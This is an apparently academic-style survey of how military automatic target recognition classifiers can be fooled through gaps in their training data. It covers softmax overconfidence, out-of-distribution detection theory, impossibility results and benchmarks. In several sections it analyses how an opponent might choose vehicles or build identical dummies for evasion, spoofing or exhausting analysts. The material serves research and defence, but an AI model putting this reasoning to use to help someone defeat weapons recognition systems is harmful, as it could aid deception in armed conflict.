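# Exploiting gaps in the training data of military target recognition systems

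## What a targeting recognition system learns and where its training data run out

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies objects such as tanks, aircraft or ships in the output of a camera, radar or other sensor. Armed forces want it for sorting more imagery than analysts can look at, and for drones and missiles that have to pick out a target without an operator's help. Most current systems learn from examples, which engineers provide by labeling images of known vehicles and adjusting a neural network until its labels match theirs. Any collection of images, however large, will lack some vehicles and show others only from certain sides or in certain weather.

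An opponent who guesses what is in a system's training data might be able to field a tank that the software overlooks, or a dummy that it labels as a tank. The guess may gain very little if the software flags the odd object as unfamiliar and an analyst takes a look. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018) reported a warning from the US Army Research Laboratory that anyone who knows a system's data can find ways to fool it. How much a guess is worth depends first on how the software gets from an image to a label.

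### From sensor to decision

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage design to Lincoln Laboratory in the United States in 1993. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along the sensor's path. Pre-screening removes the parts of a scene that obviously hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification then identifies whatever is left, sometimes down to the model (a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330, for example). Researchers now usually group the first two stages together as "detection". An object that detection removes never reaches the classifier, so missing a tank and mislabelling one are different failures.

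The classifier produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages. For class $k$ with raw score $z_k$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a system has three classes, tank, truck and personnel carrier, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "tank" about 94%. A farm machine that resembles none of the three might get raw scores of −6, −9 and −10. Softmax again gives "tank" about 94%, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentages have to add up to 100, and there is no class for "none of these". Real networks are more complicated, but the constraint is the same.

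Such a design assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the training examples, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). When this assumption fails, a classifier can assign an object of an unknown class to a known one with high confidence. Open-set recognition tries to prevent this by classifying the known classes and rejecting objects that belong to none of them. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores each input and uses a threshold to decide whether to treat it as familiar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used one of the simplest scores available, the highest softmax percentage. In the toy case, that score cannot separate the tank from the farm machine.

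Once the system has labelled an input, a weapon may act on any label above some confidence level, or the system may pass doubtful inputs to a human analyst (referral). Referral only helps if the analyst has enough time and information to judge the input. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that AI systems speed up flawed target recommendations and leave users less time, if any, to spot biases in them.

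### What counts as a gap

The training distribution is the range of objects, angles, settings and sensor conditions that the training examples came from. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as a joint probability $P^{tr}(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and use $P^{te}(X,Y)$ for the inputs that arrive in use. A low error rate in training carries over to use if the two distributions are equal and there are enough examples, but it may not if the distributions differ.

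The standard test will not reveal the difference. Developers hold back a random part of their collection, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part they held back. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, points out that high accuracy on this test guarantees little about deployment, since the held-back images are statistically the same as the training images. If nobody photographed the vehicle from behind, the test won't include that view either.

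A gap is a kind of input that can occur in use but is absent or rare in the training distribution. It helps to separate three kinds:

- **A new class.** The vehicle is of a type that nobody put in the collection. Researchers call this semantic shift. The correct response is to reject it.
- **A known class under new conditions.** The tank is in the collection, but not from this angle, or not with its turret turned, or not through this sensor. This is covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes while the right label for a given input, $P(Y|X)$, does not. The correct response is the ordinary label.
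- **A new setting.** The vehicle and the view are familiar and the surroundings are not.

The surveys also class new settings as covariate shift, which is mathematically reasonable, but new settings deserve their own entry because the cause of failure is often different. A network may rely on a shortcut, a cue such as the background that predicts the class in the training data but isn't part of the object. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog that sits in front of grass in the training images and later appears in a raincoat against a dark background. If every tank in a collection stood on the same proving ground, a network could similarly rely on the soil there to recognize tanks.

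New conditions matter more in radar than experience with photographs would suggest. Zhou and colleagues note that a fairly small change in azimuth (the compass direction of the view) or depression angle (how steeply the sensor looks down) can alter a target's dominant scattering centres, the spots that return the strongest echoes. Two SAR images of one vehicle may therefore be less alike than two photographs of it.

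An OOD detector should reject an unknown vehicle but accept a known tank seen from an odd angle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes a "full-spectrum" test of whether a detector can pick out new classes without rejecting known classes under changed conditions. A model can still classify an image correctly when the image is flagged as unfamiliar. In the radar tests by Rainey and colleagues, four versions of a classifier flagged between 48% and 92% of a set of clean simulated images as outliers, but still labelled most of the set correctly.

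### Why military data are scarce and uneven

MS COCO, a standard civilian collection, has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. MSTAR, the best-known public radar collection of military vehicles, is much smaller. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes its standard experiment as having 3,671 training images at a depression angle of 17° and 3,203 test images at 15°, covering ten vehicle types. SAMPLE, which pairs measured radar images with simulated ones, has 806 training pairs, and its azimuths run only from 10° to 80°, under a fifth of the circle. Public radar data are growing, however. Zhou and colleagues list a 2026 Chinese collection, ATRNet-STAR, with 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types.

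Training data are scarce partly because measured radar images cost far more than photographs and labelling them takes expertise. War adds to the shortage, since an army cannot put the other side's newest vehicle on a turntable to measure it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, describes conflict as harsh, changing and adversarial, all of which obstructs data collection. It concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that nobody can anticipate.

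Existing training data cover some conditions better than others. Militaries may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little from other vantage points, as Defense One observed in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on a trial in which real accuracy was nearer 25%. Simulation can fill some gaps, but SAMPLE's makers had detailed information about the actual vehicles they simulated. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* calls that a very favourable scenario, unlikely in operations, where a real vehicle may differ a good deal from the 3D model.

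In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether civilian training data could stand in for military data. The group, drawn from European research institutes and defence firms, ran eight families of public object detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage is not public, so no developer could have trained on it. The detectors had to find every person and vehicle but did not have to tell a tank from a car, which should have made the task easier. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%, a measure that combines how many detections are right with how many objects the model finds. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one sufficiently. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial views but worsened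 them on ground views. One model rose from 17.5% to 27.1% in the air and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on the ground.

These figures probably understate the models' performance a little. Some of the apparent errors arose because a predicted box left out the gun barrel, an object that civilian footage does not contain, and this omission would matter little in practice. All the aerial footage also came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so the effects of viewpoint and location cannot be separated. Still, Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data remains crucial, and their results support this.

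Scarce training data leave gaps, and may also make those gaps easier for an opponent to guess, because good data are so hard to get that many groups share the same sets, as Breaking Defense noted. But public collections are a poor guide to what a particular army holds. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that real battlefield data were training the targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control system, according to the Centre for European Policy's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. An opponent who used the public MSTAR data to guess the gaps in a system like that could be badly wrong.

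### Evasion, spoofing and exhaustion

"Fooling" a recognition system can mean evasion, spoofing or exhaustion. In evasion, the system misses a real target, rejects it or gives it a harmless label. In spoofing, the system mistakes something else for the target. In exhaustion, the defender uses up analysts' attention or ammunition on objects that did not merit it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a classifier in an experiment mislabels most unfamiliar vehicles, but the wrong labels are scattered over trucks and buses, the result is relevant to evasion but provides almost no evidence about spoofing, which requires one particular wrong label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between targeted attacks, which require a specific error, and untargeted attacks, which can use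 any error. Evasion is not quite untargeted, though, because mistaking a tank for a different model of tank does not help it evade targeting.

An OOD detector affects the three outcomes differently. If it rejects a dummy, the spoof has failed. If it rejects a real tank, the tank has evaded the system when the system discards rejected objects, but not when an analyst gets the image and recognises the tank. Each referral takes up some of the analyst's time, however, so dummies can cause exhaustion even if the analyst correctly dismisses every one.

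The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates integrity violations, where the system gives wrong outputs, from availability breakdowns, where users cannot get timely service. Exhaustion is roughly an availability problem, although NIST is describing computing services, not missile stocks. NIST also uses "evasion" for any altered input that changes a deployed model's output, including spoofing, so a reported "evasion rate" may not refer to hidden targets.

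### Two neighbouring kinds of attack

Most research on fooling image classifiers concerns small engineered changes to an input rather than gaps in training data. An attacker slightly alters the pixels of a correctly labelled picture, usually using calculations on the network itself, until the label changes. The two pictures look alike to a person. RAND, the American research organisation, considers the original pixel-by-pixel method impractical in the physical world because an adversary probably could not inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Later work studied printed patches that a camera can see.

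An input that exploits a gap need not resemble anything the system has handled correctly before. The opponent needs a guess about the training data, which is weaker knowledge than access to the network. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may present, and two of their categories fit. Evasion is a "content-constrained" problem, since the tank may look however its owner likes as long as it still works as a tank. Spoofing is less constrained, because the object need only appear real to whoever might check it, and sometimes it need not even do that.

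The line between engineered inputs and unfamiliar ones is blurred. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, which covers both cases, and Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples as one form of covariate shift. A bright patch on a vehicle roof is an engineered input and, very likely, an unfamiliar one. The important question about an experiment is whether the researchers could use the network to calculate their attack, because success with that access is weak evidence that an opponent who is only guessing would succeed.

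Data poisoning is easier to distinguish from exploiting a gap. A poisoning attacker has to insert or modify training examples before the system is deployed, while someone exploiting a gap relies on what the data already lack.

### How researchers score a detector

The two main metrics in the literature on OOD detectors share a convention that can confuse a military reader. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of the benchmark above, treats familiar inputs as the "positive" class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar object that the detector accepts as familiar, not a false alarm in the everyday sense.

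Moving the threshold trades one error against the other. A lenient threshold accepts nearly all familiar objects (a high true positive rate, TPR) and many unfamiliar ones as well (a high false positive rate, FPR). Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, which *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) writes as an integral:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

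The area under the curve is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 describes a single point on the curve. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

A detector with an FPR@95 of 60% accepts 60% of unfamiliar objects as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Given 900 familiar objects and 100 unfamiliar ones, it accepts 855 of the familiar objects and rejects 45, and it accepts 60 of the unfamiliar objects and rejects 40. If every rejection goes to an analyst, the analyst receives 85 objects, more than half of them familiar, while 60 unfamiliar objects are given known labels.

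A good AUROC does not rule this out. A detector with an FPR@95 of 60% can have an AUROC as high as about 0.97, because the AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody may ever use. The mix of objects also matters. With 9,900 familiar objects instead of 900, the same detector at the same threshold would send 535 objects to the analyst, only 40 of them unfamiliar.

Both numbers also apply to unfamiliar inputs drawn at random from a test set. An opponent would choose inputs deliberately, so if the 60 accepted objects share a trait that an outsider could guess, the system may accept the opponent's objects well over 60% of the time.

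## What theory says about recognising unfamiliar inputs

Training determines how a classifier labels its training examples and inputs much like them. The classifier also labels every other input, but the training data doesn't determine whether those labels make sense. Theorists have tried to measure how much of the unfamiliar input space a classifier labels as known targets, and have asked whether any method could learn from familiar examples alone to flag unfamiliar inputs. Most of their results are discouraging, but they cover every conceivable input, and an army can physically produce only a small fraction of those.

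### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard formulation. A recognition system reduces each image to a list of measurements, which makes the image a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Open space is the region far from any known example, where there is no good basis for assigning a label.

Many classifiers assign a known label even to inputs that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier in 2013, separates classes with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far away it is. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, such a machine learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds, then labels a raccoon "dog" because it lies on the dog side.

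Open space risk measures how much of this a classifier does:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is a point in the space, and $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the target class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the open space and all the training examples of the target. The top integral is the volume of open space that the classifier labels as the target, and the bottom one is the total volume it labels that way.

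A toy system might measure only a vehicle's length. The tanks in its training data are 6 to 8 metres long, lengths within a metre of that range count as near, and $S_o$ runs from 0 to 25 metres. The rule "longer than 5 metres is a tank" covers 20 metres, 16 of them open space, so the risk is 0.8. The rule "5 to 10 metres is a tank" covers 5 metres, 1 of them open space, so the risk is 0.2.

A system could cut the risk to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training examples, but it would then reject many real tanks. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a trade-off:

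$$\arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E\big(f(\hat{V} \cup \hat{K})\big) \right\}$$

Here, $\hat{V}$ is the set of training examples of the target, $\hat{K}$ is the set of examples of other known classes, and $R_E$ is the error on both together. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules available to the system, and the expression gives the rule with the smallest total. The designer has to choose the constant $\lambda_r$, which sets how heavily errors on known classes are weighted relative to open space risk.

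The ratio compares volumes, not probabilities. In the toy system, the metre between 24 and 25 counts as much as the metre between 9 and 10, although far fewer vehicles are 24 to 25 metres long. The result also depends on where the ball ends. If $S_o$ ran to 105 metres, the first rule's risk would be 0.96. Scheirer and colleagues call their ratio only one theoretical possibility, and Geng, Huang and Chen add in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) that the risk is hard to quantify because the unknown classes are absent from the training data. Nobody can list those classes in advance either, which is why the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes open-set recognition as only a partial answer to "unknown unknowns".

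A more basic limitation is that low open space risk protects against objects unlike the training examples, but not against spoofs that closely resemble them. A seven-metre dummy, for example, is not in the toy system's open space.

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined open space more precisely as everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training examples. They proved that if a score falls steadily with distance from known examples, a threshold on it can limit open space risk to any desired level, even zero. At the zero-risk threshold, though, the system may barely generalise beyond its examples. They also warned that rejecting low scores does not control the risk in every classifier, because some scores do not fall with distance.

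### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence score can rise with distance from the training data in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

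The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies one such function in each.

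Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the scaled image eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region class $k$ has weights $v_k$ and a constant $a_k$, and the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

Unless $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ is zero, the gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows. Softmax depends only on gaps, so the leading class's confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.2 per unit of $\alpha$, confidence is 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$.

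The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Rejecting low-confidence labels will not catch these inputs. The cause is the network's design, since Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored examples, give all classes nearly equal percentages as inputs move further from those examples.

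Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The same is true of radar images that software rescales to a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note that the technique can in principle still produce confident errors within the range, but the theorem no longer guarantees them. An unfamiliar vehicle also looks nothing like a known vehicle with its brightness multiplied by fifty. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that an opponent could fool a particular system, though it does show that a network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

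Researchers have since found several ways to remove the effect. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combined a classifier with a second network so that confidence provably falls on inputs far from the training data. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues added a "none of these" class. Its score uses squares of the network's internal values, so it exceeds the scores of the real classes when an input is far enough from the training data.

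Some networks already avoid the problem because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the internal values separately for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, and experiments on small ordinary networks were consistent with it. But a bounded output can still be confident, as it was when softmax classified the farm machine as a tank.

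All these guarantees concern inputs far from the training data, but an opponent's objects will mostly be close to it, since a modified tank is still largely a tank. Rashid and colleagues criticise one earlier remedy because it was designed only for distant inputs, with nearby unfamiliar ones left as an afterthought.

### Learning to detect what nobody has shown the system

The system can instead have a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. The detector's designers have plenty of familiar examples but, in the strict version of the problem, no unfamiliar ones.

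Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a short proof that no detector works against everything. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector flags, and suppose that half of all inputs are unfamiliar. The chance of an error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mu_{id}(A) - \mu_{ood}(A)\big)$$

where $\mu_{id}(A)$ is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags and $\mu_{ood}(A)$ is the share of unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones is wrong 12.5% of the time. If the unfamiliar inputs come from a different source and the detector flags only 5% of those, it is wrong half the time and might as well toss a coin. Such a source always exists on paper, because one can draw every unfamiliar input from the region that the detector accepts.

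This proof is almost trivial, but it is uncomfortable because the unfamiliar inputs come after the detector, just as an opponent acts after a system is deployed.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked a harder question. Perhaps each individual detector has a weakness, but a good learning method would keep improving as it received more familiar examples. They call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, a domain. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are unfamiliar (a different quantity from Hein's multiplier), the risk of a rule $h$ is

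$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{in}(h) + \alpha\,R^{out}(h)$$

where $R^{in}$ is the error on familiar inputs, including wrong labels, and $R^{out}$ is the error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single method, given $n$ familiar examples, comes ever closer to the lowest risk available as $n$ grows. It must do this at a rate that holds for every domain under consideration.

If every possible domain is under consideration, detection is learnable only for the most trivial sets of rules, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, a tank and a very good dummy may sometimes produce identical images. The best rule accepts those images if dummies are rare and rejects them if dummies are common. The training data contain no dummies, so no number of training images can determine which rule to use.

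Fang and colleagues proved in a second impossibility theorem that learning is still impossible in general when no input could come from both sources. The theorem applies to families of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification, but not here if some of the rules accept infinitely many inputs. Fang and colleagues reached parallel results for AUROC, so changing the metric does not help.

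Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. For fully connected networks and domains without overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{24,000}$ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels. A guarantee that takes hold as examples accumulate across a set of that size is of little use to someone with a few thousand radar images. A more useful finding is that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

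Other results show why the designer's assumptions about unfamiliar inputs matter. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that flagging the inputs least likely under the familiar distribution gives the best possible AUROC if the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, but an opponent has no reason to spread them that way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that any detector that reduces an input to a single score cannot tell some distributions apart, because they produce the same spread of scores.

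Adjusting the detector in the field presents a similar problem. When summer turns to winter, an army might want to reset the detector's threshold using whatever images arrive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on doing this without labels, because a change in the familiar inputs can look the same as an influx of unfamiliar ones.

### Separation, smoothness and the amount of data

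The impossibility theorems seem to conflict with test results, in which detectors often perform reasonably well. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) try to explain this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, partly by loosening the definition of learnable.

Under *uniform* learnability, a developer can state in advance a number of training examples, such as 10,000 images, that will be enough to reach a chosen accuracy in any allowed situation. Under *non-uniform* learnability, a finite number of examples is still enough in each allowed situation, but that number depends on the situation, and the developer can't state an upper limit in advance that covers them all.

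Even the looser standard cannot be met if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never occupy the same points (disjoint supports). In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's constructions, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every unfamiliar input sits at a single unknown point. However many familiar numbers the system is trained on, that point could be anywhere in the gaps between them. A detector that rejects everything in the gaps wrongly rejects most familiar inputs, but one that accepts everything there misses the unfamiliar point.

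They also show that no learning method can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain with disjoint supports, where $\alpha$ is again the unfamiliar fraction. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this floor is 9%. A system that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, so in the worst case learning reduces the error by at most one percentage point.

Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this assumption makes detection non-uniformly learnable. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, detection becomes uniformly learnable.

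Smooth densities work in a similar way. A density describes how thickly inputs are spread around each point, and smoothness here means Hölder continuity, which limits how sharply the density can change over a short distance. If supports are disjoint and the unfamiliar density is smooth, that density must be close to zero near familiar points, so small balls around the training examples contain few unfamiliar inputs. If the familiar density is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept only the places where it is high. In either case, detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable with the same limit on size.

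These guarantees are real, but they may require a great deal of data. If each measurement's range is divided into ten steps, one measurement gives ten cells and ten measurements give ten billion. A system that needs an example in or near every cell will never have enough. Open-set research has also put accuracy ahead of guarantees that hold for a limited number of examples, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) notes.

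The assumptions are also partly about the opponent. Assuming a minimum separation of $\tau$ means assuming that nobody will build anything closer to a tank than that, but a good dummy is designed to be close. A smooth unfamiliar density requires unfamiliar objects to vary gradually, whereas a factory that makes hundreds of identical dummies produces something much more like the single troublesome point. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed partly because they work with "average-case" samples.

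### Average error and chosen inputs

Suppose a detector mistakes four kinds of unfamiliar object for familiar ones 5%, 10%, 15% and 90% of the time. On a test with an even mix of the four, the average rate of these misses is 30%, which accurately describes the test.

An opponent does not have to present an even mix. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent picks the worst kind, and suppose that otherwise the pick is one of the other three at random. Those three have an average miss rate of 10%, so the overall rate in percent is

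$$M(p) = 90p + 10(1-p)$$

| Chance of picking the worst kind | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% |

At $p = 0.25$ the opponent is choosing blindly, and the miss rate equals the test average. If the opponent chooses correctly half the time, the miss rate rises to 50%, even though the detector has not changed.

Even a detector with a low average miss rate may always miss one kind of object. If a test covers 100 kinds in equal numbers and the detector misses 1% of objects overall, it could be missing every object of one kind and none of the others. With $k$ equally common kinds, the average only limits the worst kind's miss rate to $k$ times the average, which tells us nothing once that product reaches 100%. Reporting the miss rate for each kind would reveal the weak one, but only if the testers had included it.

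The 50% is also an average over right and wrong guesses. An opponent who builds 200 copies of one design will get about 180 accepted if the guess was right and about 20 if it was wrong, rather than about 100.

A miss is also not the same as success for the opponent. If the detector misses 50% of dummies and the classifier labels only a third of those "tank", the spoofing rate is about 17%. Similarly, a real tank that looks unfamiliar has not evaded recognition if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly.

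In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) designed a method that guarantees a low error rate for families of rules with a finite VC dimension, even if an adversary with full knowledge of the system picks the test inputs. The system must be allowed to abstain, and it must have the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both conditions, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with a proof that the unlabelled inputs are necessary.

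An analysis centre working through a day's satellite images could perhaps meet these conditions, but a missile that has to judge one object in the next second could not. The guarantee limits how many ordinary inputs the system rejects, but not how many of the opponent's inputs it rejects, so the opponent could still get real tanks rejected or flood the analysts with odd objects.

### How far the argument carries over to real vehicles

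The theorems allow an unfamiliar input to be anything, but a disguised tank must still work as a tank, and someone has to build and move a dummy. These constraints may rule out the objects that a detector handles worst. If the kind with a 90% miss rate in the example is impossible to build, the opponent's best remaining choice has a miss rate of 15%, half the test average. But the kinds that are easy to build could also be the ones that the detector misses. The mathematics cannot settle this, because it depends on the vehicles and the training data.

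The opponent's guess may also be poor. With $p = 0.1$, the miss rate in the example is 18%, and the opponent would have done better to choose at random. A confident but mistaken belief about an enemy's training data could easily have this effect. Trial and error would improve the guess only if the opponent could find out which attempts worked, and experiments are needed to show how well people do with such partial knowledge.

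The most serious objection is that a theorem about all possible distributions may describe none of the ones that occur. A method fails to be "learnable" if it fails in a single allowed domain, even one as contrived as the number line with one bad point. Fang and colleagues stress that the conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical settings. Most unfamiliar things a military camera sees, such as tractors, cranes and collapsed sheds, are not there to fool it, and for these an average error rate from a realistic test is probably a fair guide.

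That defence is weaker when an opponent chooses the objects. Contrived worst cases are usually ignored because they are unlikely to arise naturally, but an opponent has a reason to create them. With limited money and incomplete information, the opponent will probably achieve a miss rate between the test average and the theoretical worst case. Where it falls in that range depends heavily on how uneven the detector's errors are. If the four miss rates had been 28%, 29%, 31% and 32%, the average would still be 30%, and an opponent who correctly guessed the worst case would raise the miss rate by only two points.

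## Tests of unfamiliarity detection on ordinary photographs

Researchers run most large tests of OOD detectors on ordinary photographs because labelled photographs are plentiful. Nobody in these tests is trying to fool the system, but the results still show how uneven a detector's errors are. That unevenness largely determines what an opponent could gain by choosing inputs well.

### How a detector scores an image

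A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then combines the features into one raw score per class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common detectors by whether they use the features or the raw scores.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the raw scores. It is the highest percentage that the classifier gives to any class:

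$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p(y=c \mid x)$$

Unlike MSP, the energy score can separate the tank from the farm machine in the earlier toy example, because it keeps the overall size of the raw scores. It adds up the exponentials of the raw scores (the denominator of the softmax formula) and takes the logarithm, usually with the sign reversed. Before the reversal, a low value counts as unfamiliar. The tank's scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.07, and the farm machine's scores of −6, −9 and −10 give −5.93. Real unfamiliar objects don't always have such low raw scores.

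Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The designer averages the features of each class $c$ in the training data to get a centre $\mu_c$, and records how features vary around the centres in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For an image with features $e(x)$, the score is

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, \big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class centre, so the most familiar images score close to zero. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks distances along directions in which familiar images vary a lot and stretches the others. Suppose familiar images have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another, and the two vary independently. An image 2 units from the nearest class centre then has a squared distance of 1 if it differs only along the first feature, and 16 if it differs only along the second.

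With outlier exposure, the engineer also trains the network on images that belong to none of the classes, so that it learns to spread its percentages evenly over all the classes for those images. If this effect carries over to other unfamiliar images, their MSP should also be low.

### OpenOOD and newer tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested about 40 methods on the same image collections, at a time when most papers used their own mix. In the largest test, the known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, a standard photograph collection, and the unknown images come from five other collections. SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) count as near OOD. The far OOD collections are iNaturalist (plants only), Textures and OpenImage-O.

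The benchmark divides its ImageNet collections into near and far by how well detectors did on them, so near inputs are harder there by design. Its smaller tests, which use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes), make the division by content. On CIFAR-100, MSP did slightly worse on the far images, such as digits and textures, than on the near ones (an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.803). An input that looks nothing like the training data to a person can therefore still get past a detector.

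To show known objects under changed conditions, the full-spectrum test uses corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs.

In the 2023 results, which are now dated, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.760 on near inputs and 0.852 on far ones with ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. The best near score, 0.822, came from ASH, a method that reshapes the network's internal values, applied to a network trained with distorted copies of its images. No method led on every test. In the full-spectrum test, MSP's near score fell to 0.608, and most methods lost more than 0.10 because they flagged known objects in changed conditions as unknown.

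A system can also make this kind of rejection with near-total confidence. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes how this can happen when an image of a known object is so badly degraded that it ends up far from the stored examples. A rule that refers only doubtful cases to an analyst would miss such an image.

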